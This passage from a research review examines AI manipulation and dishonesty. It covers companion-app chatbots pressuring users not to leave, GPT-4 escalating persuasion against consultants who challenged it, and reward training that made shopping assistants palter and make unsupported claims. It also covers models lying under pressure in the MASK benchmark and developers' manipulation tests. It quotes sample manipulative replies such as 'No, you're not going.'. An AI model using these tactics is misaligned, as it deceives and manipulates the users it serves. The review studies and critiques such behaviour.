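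## Manipulation that nobody asked for, in companion apps and at work

The models on Reddit, like those in nearly every earlier experiment, had instructions to change people's minds. Most people use chatbots for something else, such as company or help with a report. Researchers have looked for unrequested pressure in companion apps when users say goodbye, and in an office task when consultants questioned a model's advice.

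### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. Most make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so the companies behind them benefit when people keep chatting. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what the chatbots write when a user tries to leave.

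People don't have to say goodbye to software, so the researchers first checked whether they do. Users said goodbye in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two datasets from newer chatbots. Among some of the longest conversations, the share was over 50%.

The researchers then collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and the wellness app Flourish. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". No real user wrote these goodbyes, although the paper's abstract mentions "real farewells". Two of the researchers labelled the replies and agreed almost perfectly, but they had also devised the categories, so their agreement doesn't show that users would find the same replies manipulative.

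They found manipulative tactics in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish produced none. The average for the other five apps was 37.4%, or 31% with Flourish included. The paper's closing discussion still gives the figure as "nearly half", which these counts don't support. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas says the number was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated".

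| Reply to a goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average time people then stayed | Wish to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
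| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user were staying | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | | 16 seconds | 46 |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic.)

The times come from an experiment in which 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot named Jessie. Everyone then had to send a goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply, after which they could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. Fear of missing out worked best, with people sending an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral goodbye. The paper's headline figure of a 14-fold increase comes from this comparison, and it is so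 large because people who got the neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote again.

People who stayed longer were often still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were going. About 43% answered politely, and 15% objected ("Are you threatening me?"). Everyone who got the fear-of-missing-out reply showed curiosity, which is natural because the chatbot had just promised to tell them something more.

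De Freitas and colleagues also had participants rate how they had felt right after Jessie's reply, and used the ratings in a mediation analysis, as Schoenegger and colleagues did for emphatic wording. Curiosity accounted for some of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages but not the extra time, and neither guilt nor enjoyment had a significant effect. As in the paid quiz, the evidence is only correlational, and people gave the ratings after they had stayed or left.

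"I exist solely for you" looks like a plain attempt to cause guilt. A judge reading the text would recognise a human tactic, but there is no sign that it worked by making people feel guilty. That may be because they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. De Freitas found in an earlier study, described by Harvard Gazette, that about half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with their companion, and such users might well feel guilty about leaving. In a third experiment, the fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, but this is little evidence about a relationship that has lasted a year. Participants rated continuing the chat as no more enjoyable after that reply than after a neutral goodbye.

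The last column of the table comes from 1,137 people who read a short exchange from an invented app, with a slightly cooler neutral goodbye. Restraint and emotional neglect made them much more inclined to stop using the app, but fear of missing out did not. De Freitas explains in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. Yet the readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, so they seem to have noticed something and not minded much. Noticing may still offer some protection. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reports that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

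### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

People at work use AI to get the right answer rather than companionship, but it may still try to persuade them. Researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick studied Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, GPT-4 defended its recommendation more intensely when employees questioned it or objected, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing".

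Accounts of the study give different sample sizes. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the full sample of 244 consultants. Walsh gives 72, the number who tried to validate GPT-4's output, for instance by asking it to justify a claim or pointing out an inconsistency. So only about 30% of the consultants provide evidence of how the model reacts to a challenge.

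Walsh describes an escalation in three steps. GPT-4 first added statistics and other information in support of its original conclusion. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised more effort and transparency, without changing the conclusion. After still more questions, it drew on a wider mixture of arguments and reassurances. The researchers sorted these into the three classical kinds of appeal that Yeo and colleagues also used:

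- *Credibility*: GPT-4 apologised for errors but treated them as minor, displayed its calculations, or shifted the blame ("it seems you did not provide any financial data").
- *Logic*: It compared the brands using precise-looking figures, some of them weakly supported, and reframed the analysis to fit its first answer.
- *Emotion*: It repeated the consultant's own wording, praised their input, and wrote about what "we" had found.

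MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 gave people large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested. This resembles the political conversations, where models made more claims than anyone could check.

It is uncertain how many consultants saw the full escalation. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a less reliable secondary account, reports 132 validation attempts. If that is right, the 72 consultants averaged fewer than two attempts each, and many would never have reached the third step.

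The consultants also chose when to challenge the model. A person who asks GPT-4 to justify a recommendation has asked for arguments, so further arguments aren't always unrequested persuasion. To separate the effect of a challenge from that of any follow-up question, researchers could randomly assign people to object, ask for a justification, or ask for something neutral, such as a summary.

How often GPT-4 was defending a wrong answer also matters. Walsh writes that it pushed its suggestions "even when they were wrong", but gives no rate. When the recommendation was right and the consultant's objection mistaken, GPT-4 should have kept its position, and showing its calculations would have been rational persuasion. A model that gave way to every objection would have the opposite fault, agreeing with users to please them. The three appeals aren't enough to distinguish these cases, because an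 honest analyst also shows calculations and apologises for mistakes.

The education researcher Downes (2026) doubts that the business case has a correct answer. He adds that a business student might defend their work against a professor in the same way, and that a language model asked to validate its answer imitates how people respond to such a request. He also points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023. The model's age is a serious limit, given how much GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 differed in the reasoning quiz.

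### Measuring indifference to the truth

The goodbyes and the consultants' transcripts don't show whether a model's statements followed what it otherwise treated as true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Machine Bullshit*, using Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as talk indifferent to the truth.

In their main test, a customer using a shopping assistant wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table that shows whether the cheapest product has the feature or leaves that entry blank. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a form of training that makes a model produce more of the answers that evaluators rate highly. Here, the training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

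The training made one model, Llama-3-8b, far more likely to tell customers that a product had a feature when the table didn't support that claim. The share of answers making the claim rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the table had no entry for the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it showed that the product lacked the feature.

To find out whether the model had become confused or had stopped reporting what it knew, Liang and colleagues calculated a *Bullshit Index*. They asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to the feature being present. This is *p*, which they treat as the model's belief. They then recorded what the model told the customer, as *y*: 1 for a claim that the feature was there and 0 for a claim that it wasn't. If *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many conversations, then:

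Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|

A car seller who praises good cars and admits the faults of bad ones has a correlation near 1 and an index near 0. A seller who always says the opposite of what he believes also has an index near 0, because his correlation is near −1 and the index ignores the sign. A seller whose claims have nothing to do with his beliefs has an index near 1. After the training, the models' index was 0.285 higher (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Their multiple-choice answers had not worsened to the same extent, so the researchers conclude that the models still largely tracked the truth but had become less committed to reporting it.

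This is better evidence about a model's relation to the truth than a transcript, and it counts against honest error. But the index doesn't cleanly separate bullshit from lying. A seller who tells every customer that the car is sound gets a high index because his claims don't depend on what he knows, yet he is lying whenever he knows the car is faulty. The trained model may be doing something similar when it says a product has a feature that its table shows is missing. The index describes a habit over many statements and can't classify any single one. It also assumes that a multiple-choice answer reveals what the model "believed" while talking to the customer.

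### What the training did to each kind of bullshit

Liang and colleagues also had a language model label four kinds of misleading talk, adapted from descriptions of human bullshit. It labeled the shopping conversations and a broader set of 2,400 scenarios in which an assistant recommends products or gives advice. The last two columns show how much worse off shoppers were when the assistant used a tactic, with the other three held constant. More negative numbers mean worse purchases.

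| Kind | Meaning | Increase in shopping | Increase in the broader set | Effect on shoppers before training | Effect after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim | 26.8% | 9.9% | −0.15 | Not significant |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead | 57.8% | 7.9% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
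| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Meanwhile, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, so the training achieved its goal but also made the assistant more misleading. Paltering increased most in the shopping conversations and became the most harmful tactic. In one example of paltering from the broader set, an assistant mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. This is the first evidence in these studies that rewarding a model for pleasing people can teach it to palter more. Shi and colleagues suspected that this could happen when evaluators can't detect paltering.

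The labels are much less certain than the changes in outright claims. When people labelled the same texts, they agreed little more than by chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18). The language model used as a judge matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but a majority can be narrow. The model also had to judge whether a true statement was meant to mislead, which may not be clear from the text. The finding that the assistant became more misleading is more reliable than the ranking of the four kinds.

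All four kinds also became more common when the researchers told assistants to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's. Unverified claims rose by about 26% for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking models to reason step by step before answering consistently increased empty rhetoric and paltering, and didn't make the models more honest.

### Copied, rewarded or designed

One explanation for unrequested manipulation is that models copy it from human writing, which includes the words of jealous partners, pushy salespeople and analysts who won't admit a mistake. The companion that grabbed a user's arm described the action between asterisks, as people do in online role-play. On three of the apps, De Freitas and colleagues chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.ai advertises "millions of user-created Characters". If a user had written one of them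 as a possessive boyfriend, the model would only be playing that part when it replied possessively. Copying from human writing could also explain the 8.8% cue rate of Google DeepMind's uninstructed model.

The evidence is strongest for training on approval, because Liang and colleagues compared the same models before and after that training. But the models were small, and the researchers rewarded the satisfaction of shoppers who couldn't check the answer. Commercial developers also reward other qualities, including accuracy.

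Approval also fits the companion apps badly. People didn't enjoy the manipulative goodbyes, and several tactics made them want to quit, so training on users' ratings would probably remove such replies. Training on time spent in the app could preserve them. But in that case one would expect the most effective tactic to be the most common, and fear of missing out appeared in only 16% of manipulative replies. Premature exit appeared in 34%, although it kept people for less than half as long. Hosts often say "leaving already?" to their guests, so copying explains this ranking at least as well. (The comparison is rough, since the experiment used one example of each tactic on people who had only just met the chatbot.)

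A company might also write the behaviour into its product, for instance by instructing the chatbot to keep users talking. The conflicting-interest prompts show that an instruction can have this kind of effect, and Flourish, where no manipulation was found, shows that companion apps don't have to manipulate people. But Flourish may also use a different model, and it has a different purpose from an app full of fictional characters. How an app earns money doesn't reliably predict its behaviour either. Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five manipulative apps, while Replika had no advertising and a rate more than twice as high. De Freitas and colleagues don't settle what causes the behaviour or whether the designers know about it. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers behind the consultant study, is more confident. She tells Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are "designed for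 adoption and stickiness", but transcripts can't show what OpenAI designed its model to do.

Researchers could separate these causes by sending the same goodbyes and objections to one model after it has learned from text, after approval training, and inside the finished product. A tactic that was already common after the model learned from text would have come from human writing. If the tactic appeared only in the product, the likely cause would be the company's instructions or the character description, and researchers could test each by removing it. They would still need the company's internal records to establish whether the manipulation was intended. If those records showed that the company tested clingy goodbyes against neutral ones and kept those that lengthened sessions, it would have chosen to manipulate its users, regardless of where the wording came from.

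The causes can also combine. A model may learn the line "leaving already?" from novels, use it more often after training that rewards longer sessions, and use it even more when playing a lonely character.

### Likenesses that nobody has measured

None of these studies gave people the same task as the AI, so the comparisons with human manipulators are analogies. De Freitas, in the interview with Karpas, compares a manipulative companion to a needy friend or an abusive partner, and Walsh compares GPT-4 to a salesperson. Some participants made similar comparisons, including one who wrote on Reddit that Jessie's reply was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. The researchers measured how people responded, and many gave the chatbot the kind of polite excuses they might give a friend ("Maybe after 8:00 pm EST").

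In 68% of cases in the shopping test, the trained Llama model claimed that a product had a feature it lacked. In the experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 55% of the car sellers lied when they could. The difference could come entirely from the test conditions, because the sellers chose between two ready-made replies, while the model wrote its own answers after training that rewarded customer satisfaction.

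Researchers could make better comparisons by applying the goodbye labels to text conversations between friends, where "leaving already?" may be just as common and mean only that someone enjoyed the chat. They could also calculate a Bullshit Index for human salespeople by asking them privately what they believe about each product and recording what they tell customers. Finally, they could have a junior consultant defend the same clothing-brand recommendation against the same objections GPT-4 faced, with a bonus for getting the answer right.

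## How to measure the comparison, and what it means for honesty and manipulation tests

To fairly compare how people and AI mislead, researchers would need to give both the same task, check what each says, find out what each believes, and measure how well each persuades when required to tell the truth. Researchers have done parts of this in separate experiments, but no experiment so far has combined them.

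### What a fair comparison needs

The reasoning quiz is a good starting point, because people and GPT-5 argued about the same questions with similar targets. A new version should give both the same permission to lie, since it is unclear whether the human persuaders had it. The human persuaders would need a bonus for success, as in the paid quiz. Some should also know physics and probability well, because otherwise a difference in knowledge could look like a difference in how people and AI persuade.

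The researchers would assign right and wrong answers at random and report the results for each separately. This takes many participants. People's truth advantage in the quiz was about twice GPT-5's, but with only 263 final conversations, Jones and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference was real. By a rough calculation, an experiment would need between about 900 and 1,700 such conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. (The lower figure comes from comparing percentages, the higher one from comparing odds, as the researchers did.)

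Next, someone has to pick out every checkable claim and fact-check it. The assigned answer needs a separate score from the claims that support it, because the quiz's label for false statements mixed the two. Human fact-checkers should also review a sample from each group, because an LLM judge that works well on one model's conversations may do worse on people's.

Misleading statements are harder to score. The two raters in the quiz had a kappa of 0.36 for them, compared with 0.48 to 0.86 for the other labels. As Shi and colleagues point out, a rater has to judge what listeners would infer from a true statement. Researchers could instead measure the inference by showing the statement to new readers, asking what they now believe, and comparing their answers with the facts. Rogers and colleagues did something similar when they recorded what the land sellers expected the buyer to build. Researchers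 who use this method should still report how much the readers agree.

To find out whether a false claim was a lie, researchers need to know what the persuader believed. Human persuaders in the quiz had answered every question beforehand, which shows what they thought of the assigned answer but not whether they believed the claims they used to support it, such as one persuader's claim that helium defies gravity. After each conversation, researchers could give persuaders a list of their own claims and pay them for correctly marking which were true. A model could get the same list in a new conversation that doesn't mention persuasion. The two checks aren't quite equivalent, because a person remembers making the claims and may want to stand by them.

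Finally, the researchers would tell some people and some models to argue without saying anything false. In the conspiracy experiments, this instruction weakened GPT-4o's case for the theories, but it wasn't tested on human persuaders. If it reduced people's persuasiveness less than the AI's, that would suggest people depend less on falsehoods. The researchers would have to analyse persuaders who changed sides as a separate group, since they caused much of GPT-4o's loss.

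### Why the mix of true and false positions matters

An example from the quiz shows what can go wrong when researchers report one average for all positions. The rates of false statements for wrong and right answers were 96% and 4.8% for GPT-5, and 88% and 35% for people. If *p* is the share of conversations in which the assigned answer is right, the overall percentages are:

AI: 96 × (1 − *p*) + 4.8 × *p* = 96 − 91.2*p*

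People: 88 × (1 − *p*) + 35 × *p* = 88 − 53*p*

| Share of right answers (*p*) | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 88% |
| 0.21 | 77% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.73 | 29% | 49% |
| 1 | 5% | 35% |

People do worse than the AI when half of the answers are right, but better when fewer than about 21% are. The persuaders behave the same way in every row, and only the mix of positions changes.

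This illustration assumes that the four rates stay fixed, but they might not. For example, people who keep having to defend wrong answers might give up more often. Small errors in the rates would also shift the crossing point a lot. If GPT-5's rate for wrong answers had been 92% instead of 96%, the AI would do worse only below about 12%. If people's rate had been 84% instead of 88%, the AI would do worse below about 28%.

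The problem also affects the published averages. Jones and colleagues report false statements in 51% of AI conversations and 49% of human ones, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The AI figure covers all four experiments, in which about half of the assigned answers were right. People were persuaders only in the fourth experiment, where the design implies that about 73% of the assigned answers were right. With that mix, GPT-5 would have made false statements in about 29% of its conversations.

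Random assignment also removes a difference that matters outside the laboratory, where persuaders usually choose their own side. The models could answer the quiz questions when asked directly, while the students who first tried them got 47% right. If everyone argued for the answer they believed, *p* would be close to 1 for the AI and about 0.5 for people, so the gap would be much wider than in any row of the table. Researchers should give both the same positions when comparing methods, but use the positions each would really argue for when predicting who would leave listeners better informed. In a disinformation campaign, *p* might be near 0 for either kind of persuader.

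### Testing what a model believes

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is the best-known test of whether a model says what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 1,500 situations, which give a model a reason to lie. Each situation concerns one fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%).

The test has three steps:

1. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to state something false. For instance, it might ask for a press statement on behalf of an official who wants poverty to look almost solved.
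2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact three times without any pressure. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions to check that the model's answers are consistent.
3. An LLM judge works out what each reply claims about the fact, and a program compares the claims.

A model lies if what it states under pressure differs from what it says when asked neutrally, and it is mistaken if its neutral answer is false. Suppose the true figure is 11.4% and the model is under pressure when it writes a press statement. If it gives 11.4% when asked neutrally but 5% in the press statement, it has lied. If it gives 5% both times, it has made an honest error. If it gives 5% when asked neutrally but 11.4% in the press statement, it has lied even though its statement is true, like a seller who wrongly thinks his car is faulty and calls it sound.

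*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises several forms the pressure takes. Some prompts privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Others ask it to invent statistics, write disinformation, continue a draft that contains a falsehood, or stand by a false answer it gave earlier.

Several of the models from the persuasion experiments were in MASK's first round of tests. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of situations, GPT-4.5 in 43.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 33.4% and Llama 3.1 405B in 28.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that MASK measures something other than knowledge.

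### Where belief tests fail

MASK doesn't count bullshit as lying. If a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief, so nothing it says under pressure can count as contradicting a belief. The trader who took a car yesterday and knows nothing about its history would not count as a liar when he says it has never had problems.

Evasive answers don't count as lies either, so a model can improve its score by refusing to commit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest lying rate among the leading models in 2025, at 26.6%. But no leading model clearly told the truth in more than 46% of situations, so Claude must have evaded, refused or had no clear belief in at least 27%.

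The researchers also assumed, without checking, that the model meant to mislead people. They wrote situations in which its output could plausibly deceive someone, and they avoided names like "John Doe" that might reveal the situation was a test. Shi and colleagues list ways to look for this intent, such as reading the model's written reasoning, examining its internal activity, and checking whether it does what it said it would.

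A test that checks a single fact can miss lies about everything else. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives an example from MASK in which the model assists a church's staff. The test checks only whether the staff know about rodents in the building, so a reply could falsely describe the kitchen as spotless without contradicting the fact being checked. When the researchers had another model read whole conversations and judge whether they contained lies, its verdicts agreed poorly with MASK's labels, and it often found lies in conversations labelled honest. The second model could also be wrong, but the researchers read examples themselves and frequently agreed with it. They regard the problem as less serious when MASK is used to compare models' overall tendencies than when someone needs to identify individual lies.

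The automated judge also makes mistakes. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts differed from the judge's on about 20 of them (86.4% agreement). A gap of one percentage point, like the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, is therefore too small to mean much.

A high honesty score does not show that a model would be bad at deceiving people. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK honesty scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game, a role that involves deceiving the other players. The researchers expected honest models to win less often. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model, though the researchers draw no firm conclusion from 12 data points. A model that seldom lies in MASK might still lie well when a game or a user's instructions require it.

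### Honesty scores in 2026

Developers and researchers have continued to use MASK, but with different rules:

| Model | Result | Difference in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | Lied in 27% of situations (Grok 4: 43%) | xAI modified the questions |
| Code World Model | About 45% honest | The judge could also read the model's reasoning |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3% honest | The judge could also read the model's reasoning |
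| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.6% honest | One pressure prompt per question |
| Grok 4.5 | Lied in 0.67% of situations | Obvious role-play didn't count as lying |
| Grok 4.6 | Lied in 1.90% of situations | Obvious role-play didn't count as lying |

The results for Code World Model and gpt-oss-120b come from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Scores fell when the judge saw only the final answer, so some models must have stated the truth in their reasoning and then told the user something else. An ordinary user may never see that reasoning, so the lower score better reflects what the user is told.

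Activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it writes, raised Llama's score to 81.2%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports larger gains on well-known facts than on statistics. Steering is a promising way to reduce lies, but invented statistics were among the most common problems in the persuasion experiments.

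xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) suggests that the model lied less than Grok 4 because it was better at following instructions. If so, the lying score partly measures how well a model follows instructions. The same improvement had a drawback in xAI's safety audit, where prompts encouraging misuse succeeded in 32% of cases with Grok 4.20 and 16% with Grok 4. A model that becomes more honest because it follows instructions may also deceive more reliably when told to.

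The fall to below 1% came after xAI changed how it scored the answers. A footnote in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* says that a reply doesn't count as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and not stating a genuine belief. That is reasonable when the user asked for a story, but less so for persuasion, because the person being persuaded may not know the model is playing a role. Under xAI's rule, Claude's invented history of science class in the paid quiz might not count as a lie because of the role-play prompt, even though the person it was talking to could still believe it.

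Developers can also rely too much on a single score like this. In 2025, xAI's condition for releasing a model was a lying rate below 50% on MASK. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues dangerous goals of its own. According to the same post, xAI then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%. The company argued that this wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect the model to be widely used as a general assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the score as a "release indicator" rather than a pass-or-fail requirement.

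### What each kind of test misses

The car sellers and a few of the earlier cases show how the tests differ:

| What the persuader does | Fact-check | Belief test | List of manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmly claims that a car he knows is faulty has never had problems | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Repeats a previous owner's false assurance and believes it | Finds it | Treats it as an error | Misses it |
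| Praises the ride when the buyer asks about breakdowns | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Mentions a real unpaid day off to make the buyer feel guilty | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Invents a life story on an anonymous forum | Usually can't check it | Could find it | Misses it |
| Makes 37 claims in a short conversation, nearly all true | Finds only the false ones | Finds only the lies | Misses it |

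Ren and colleagues designed MASK to detect only explicit falsehoods and excluded lies of omission, so it does not cover the third row. A misleading but true argument therefore passes, as does much of the slanted material from the political conversations.

Google DeepMind's eight cues, by contrast, can miss false claims. Claude's story about Luther and the monastery register contained none of the cues, but a fact-checker or a neutral question about Luther's name would have shown that it was false.

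Even together, the three kinds of test would miss a palter, a true statement used to mislead. Shi and colleagues recommend adding two more versions to any test of factual claims. One would check whether the model mentions all the relevant facts, and the other whether it presents them in a misleading way. In the car example, the first would check whether the seller mentions the mechanic's two repairs, and the second could ask readers how reliable they think the car is. The first is easier to score, because someone can list in advance what an honest answer should include.

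### How developers define and test manipulation

Developers' safety frameworks mostly define manipulation by the harm it could cause. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. One covers "models with high manipulative capabilities" that someone could misuse to cause large-scale harm. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced this threshold in September, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation among four areas of severe risk.

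This definition leaves out much of what the experiments studied. It covers people who misuse a model, so it doesn't fit a companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty without being asked to. The 2026 framework adds lower thresholds for significant but less severe risks, but these cover only AI research, misalignment, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones, not manipulation.

Google DeepMind's testing is more informative than its definition. Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on the evaluations from its manipulation study. Because these evaluations measure persuasion as well as cues, they could detect a persuasive falsehood that contained none of the cues, though they couldn't distinguish it from a good argument. The company still calls the threshold exploratory.

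xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) also names harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. Its definition matches Google DeepMind's almost word for word, although it credits the term to the EU Code of Practice. The framework puts a model's tendency to deceive users under a different risk, loss of control. That makes it easy to test honesty and manipulation separately and never look at a model that manipulates people by deceiving them.

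xAI tested Grok 4.20 for manipulation with a game called MakeMeSay. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a codeword. It can't use the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities posed no significant risk. That conclusion is much too strong for the evidence. The target was a small AI model, and steering it towards a word has little in common with convincing a person that a false claim is true. In the political conversations, the main factor was the number of claims a model made, which the game doesn't measure. The Grok 4.6 model card covers honesty and agreement with users but has no section on manipulation.

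Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) likewise includes harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds, so the term has become fairly standard. But the results still may not be comparable, because one company can test conversations with thousands of people while another tests a word game between two models.

### What European law requires

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if further conditions are met. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

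Most of the experiments measured less than the ban requires. A quiz taker who comes to believe that Darwin sailed on the Endeavour has not made a harmful decision. The companion chatbot research comes closer, because manipulative replies kept people chatting for longer. An extra minute of chatting is hardly significant harm, though extra minutes repeated over months might be. To apply the ban, an investigator would need to compare people's decisions with and without the technique and then establish the harm. Counting guilt appeals could help show only that the system used the technique.

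The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, developers of the most capable models should assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. Unlike the ban, the Code's definition includes distorting the beliefs as well as the behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Developers have considerable freedom in how they test for this. The experiments give little support for singling out personalised targeting, since information about the target added very little to persuasion.

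### Whether AI should only have to match people

Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide how honest an AI persuader should be. One option is to require that it mislead people no more than the human persuasion it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues' observation that human political persuasion is often selective or misleading supports this approach. If a campaign replaced careless canvassers with a more accurate AI, voters would be better informed even if the AI still made some mistakes, but a rule requiring perfect accuracy would prevent the replacement.

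But this standard depends on what researchers count. An AI with the same error rate per claim as a debater would meet it, but could still tell each voter eight times as many falsehoods by making eight times as many claims. The result can also reverse when the mix of positions changes, as the quiz example showed. The AI may also replace a neutral source rather than a persuader.

Human behaviour is also a low standard for honesty. In the car experiment, 71% of the people who could palter misled the buyer. If a chatbot did so half the time, a dealer could defend it as more honest than the dealership's staff.

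Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, sets a stricter standard of honesty than people usually hold each other to. It says Claude should not tell even the white lies that many people consider kind, or create false impressions with technically true statements or selective framing. Tarsney's definition of deception is similarly strict. A statement is deceptive, roughly, if it leads people to a belief they wouldn't endorse under better conditions for judging it, so applying the definition doesn't require proving what the model intended.

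One reason for a stricter standard is that models repeat their mistakes, as GPT-5 did with the billiard-ball question. If one person gets Everest's height wrong, few people hear the mistake, but a popular model could give the same wrong figure to millions.

Another reason is that having to be truthful seems to make persuaders only slightly less effective when they are arguing for something true. It hardly weakened GPT-4o's case against conspiracy theories. This is one experiment with one model, but it suggests that a ban on false claims would mostly hinder people who want to spread falsehoods.

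The stricter standard is harder to enforce for misleading statements than for false ones. Every short answer leaves something out, and raters often disagree about whether an omission misleads. A model that tried to prevent every misunderstanding might bury its answer in qualifications. The constitution's honesty rules apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts, so a persuasive essay that a user requests doesn't count as lying. The user knows that the essay is one-sided, but a later reader may not. Other parts of the constitution deal with harm to third parties, but the honesty rules alone would not cover most of the experiments, because researchers assigned the model a position.

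The stricter standard seems better for false claims, because models can avoid many of them on request and fact-checkers can measure the result. Until researchers can score misleading statements reliably, comparing models with people is more practical for those. Researchers could show readers messages from human and AI sellers, ask them the same questions about the car, and see which messages left more readers with a false belief. A chatbot that praised the ride might do no worse than the human sellers in this test, but Anthropic's stricter rule would require it not to leave the buyer thinking the car had never broken down.
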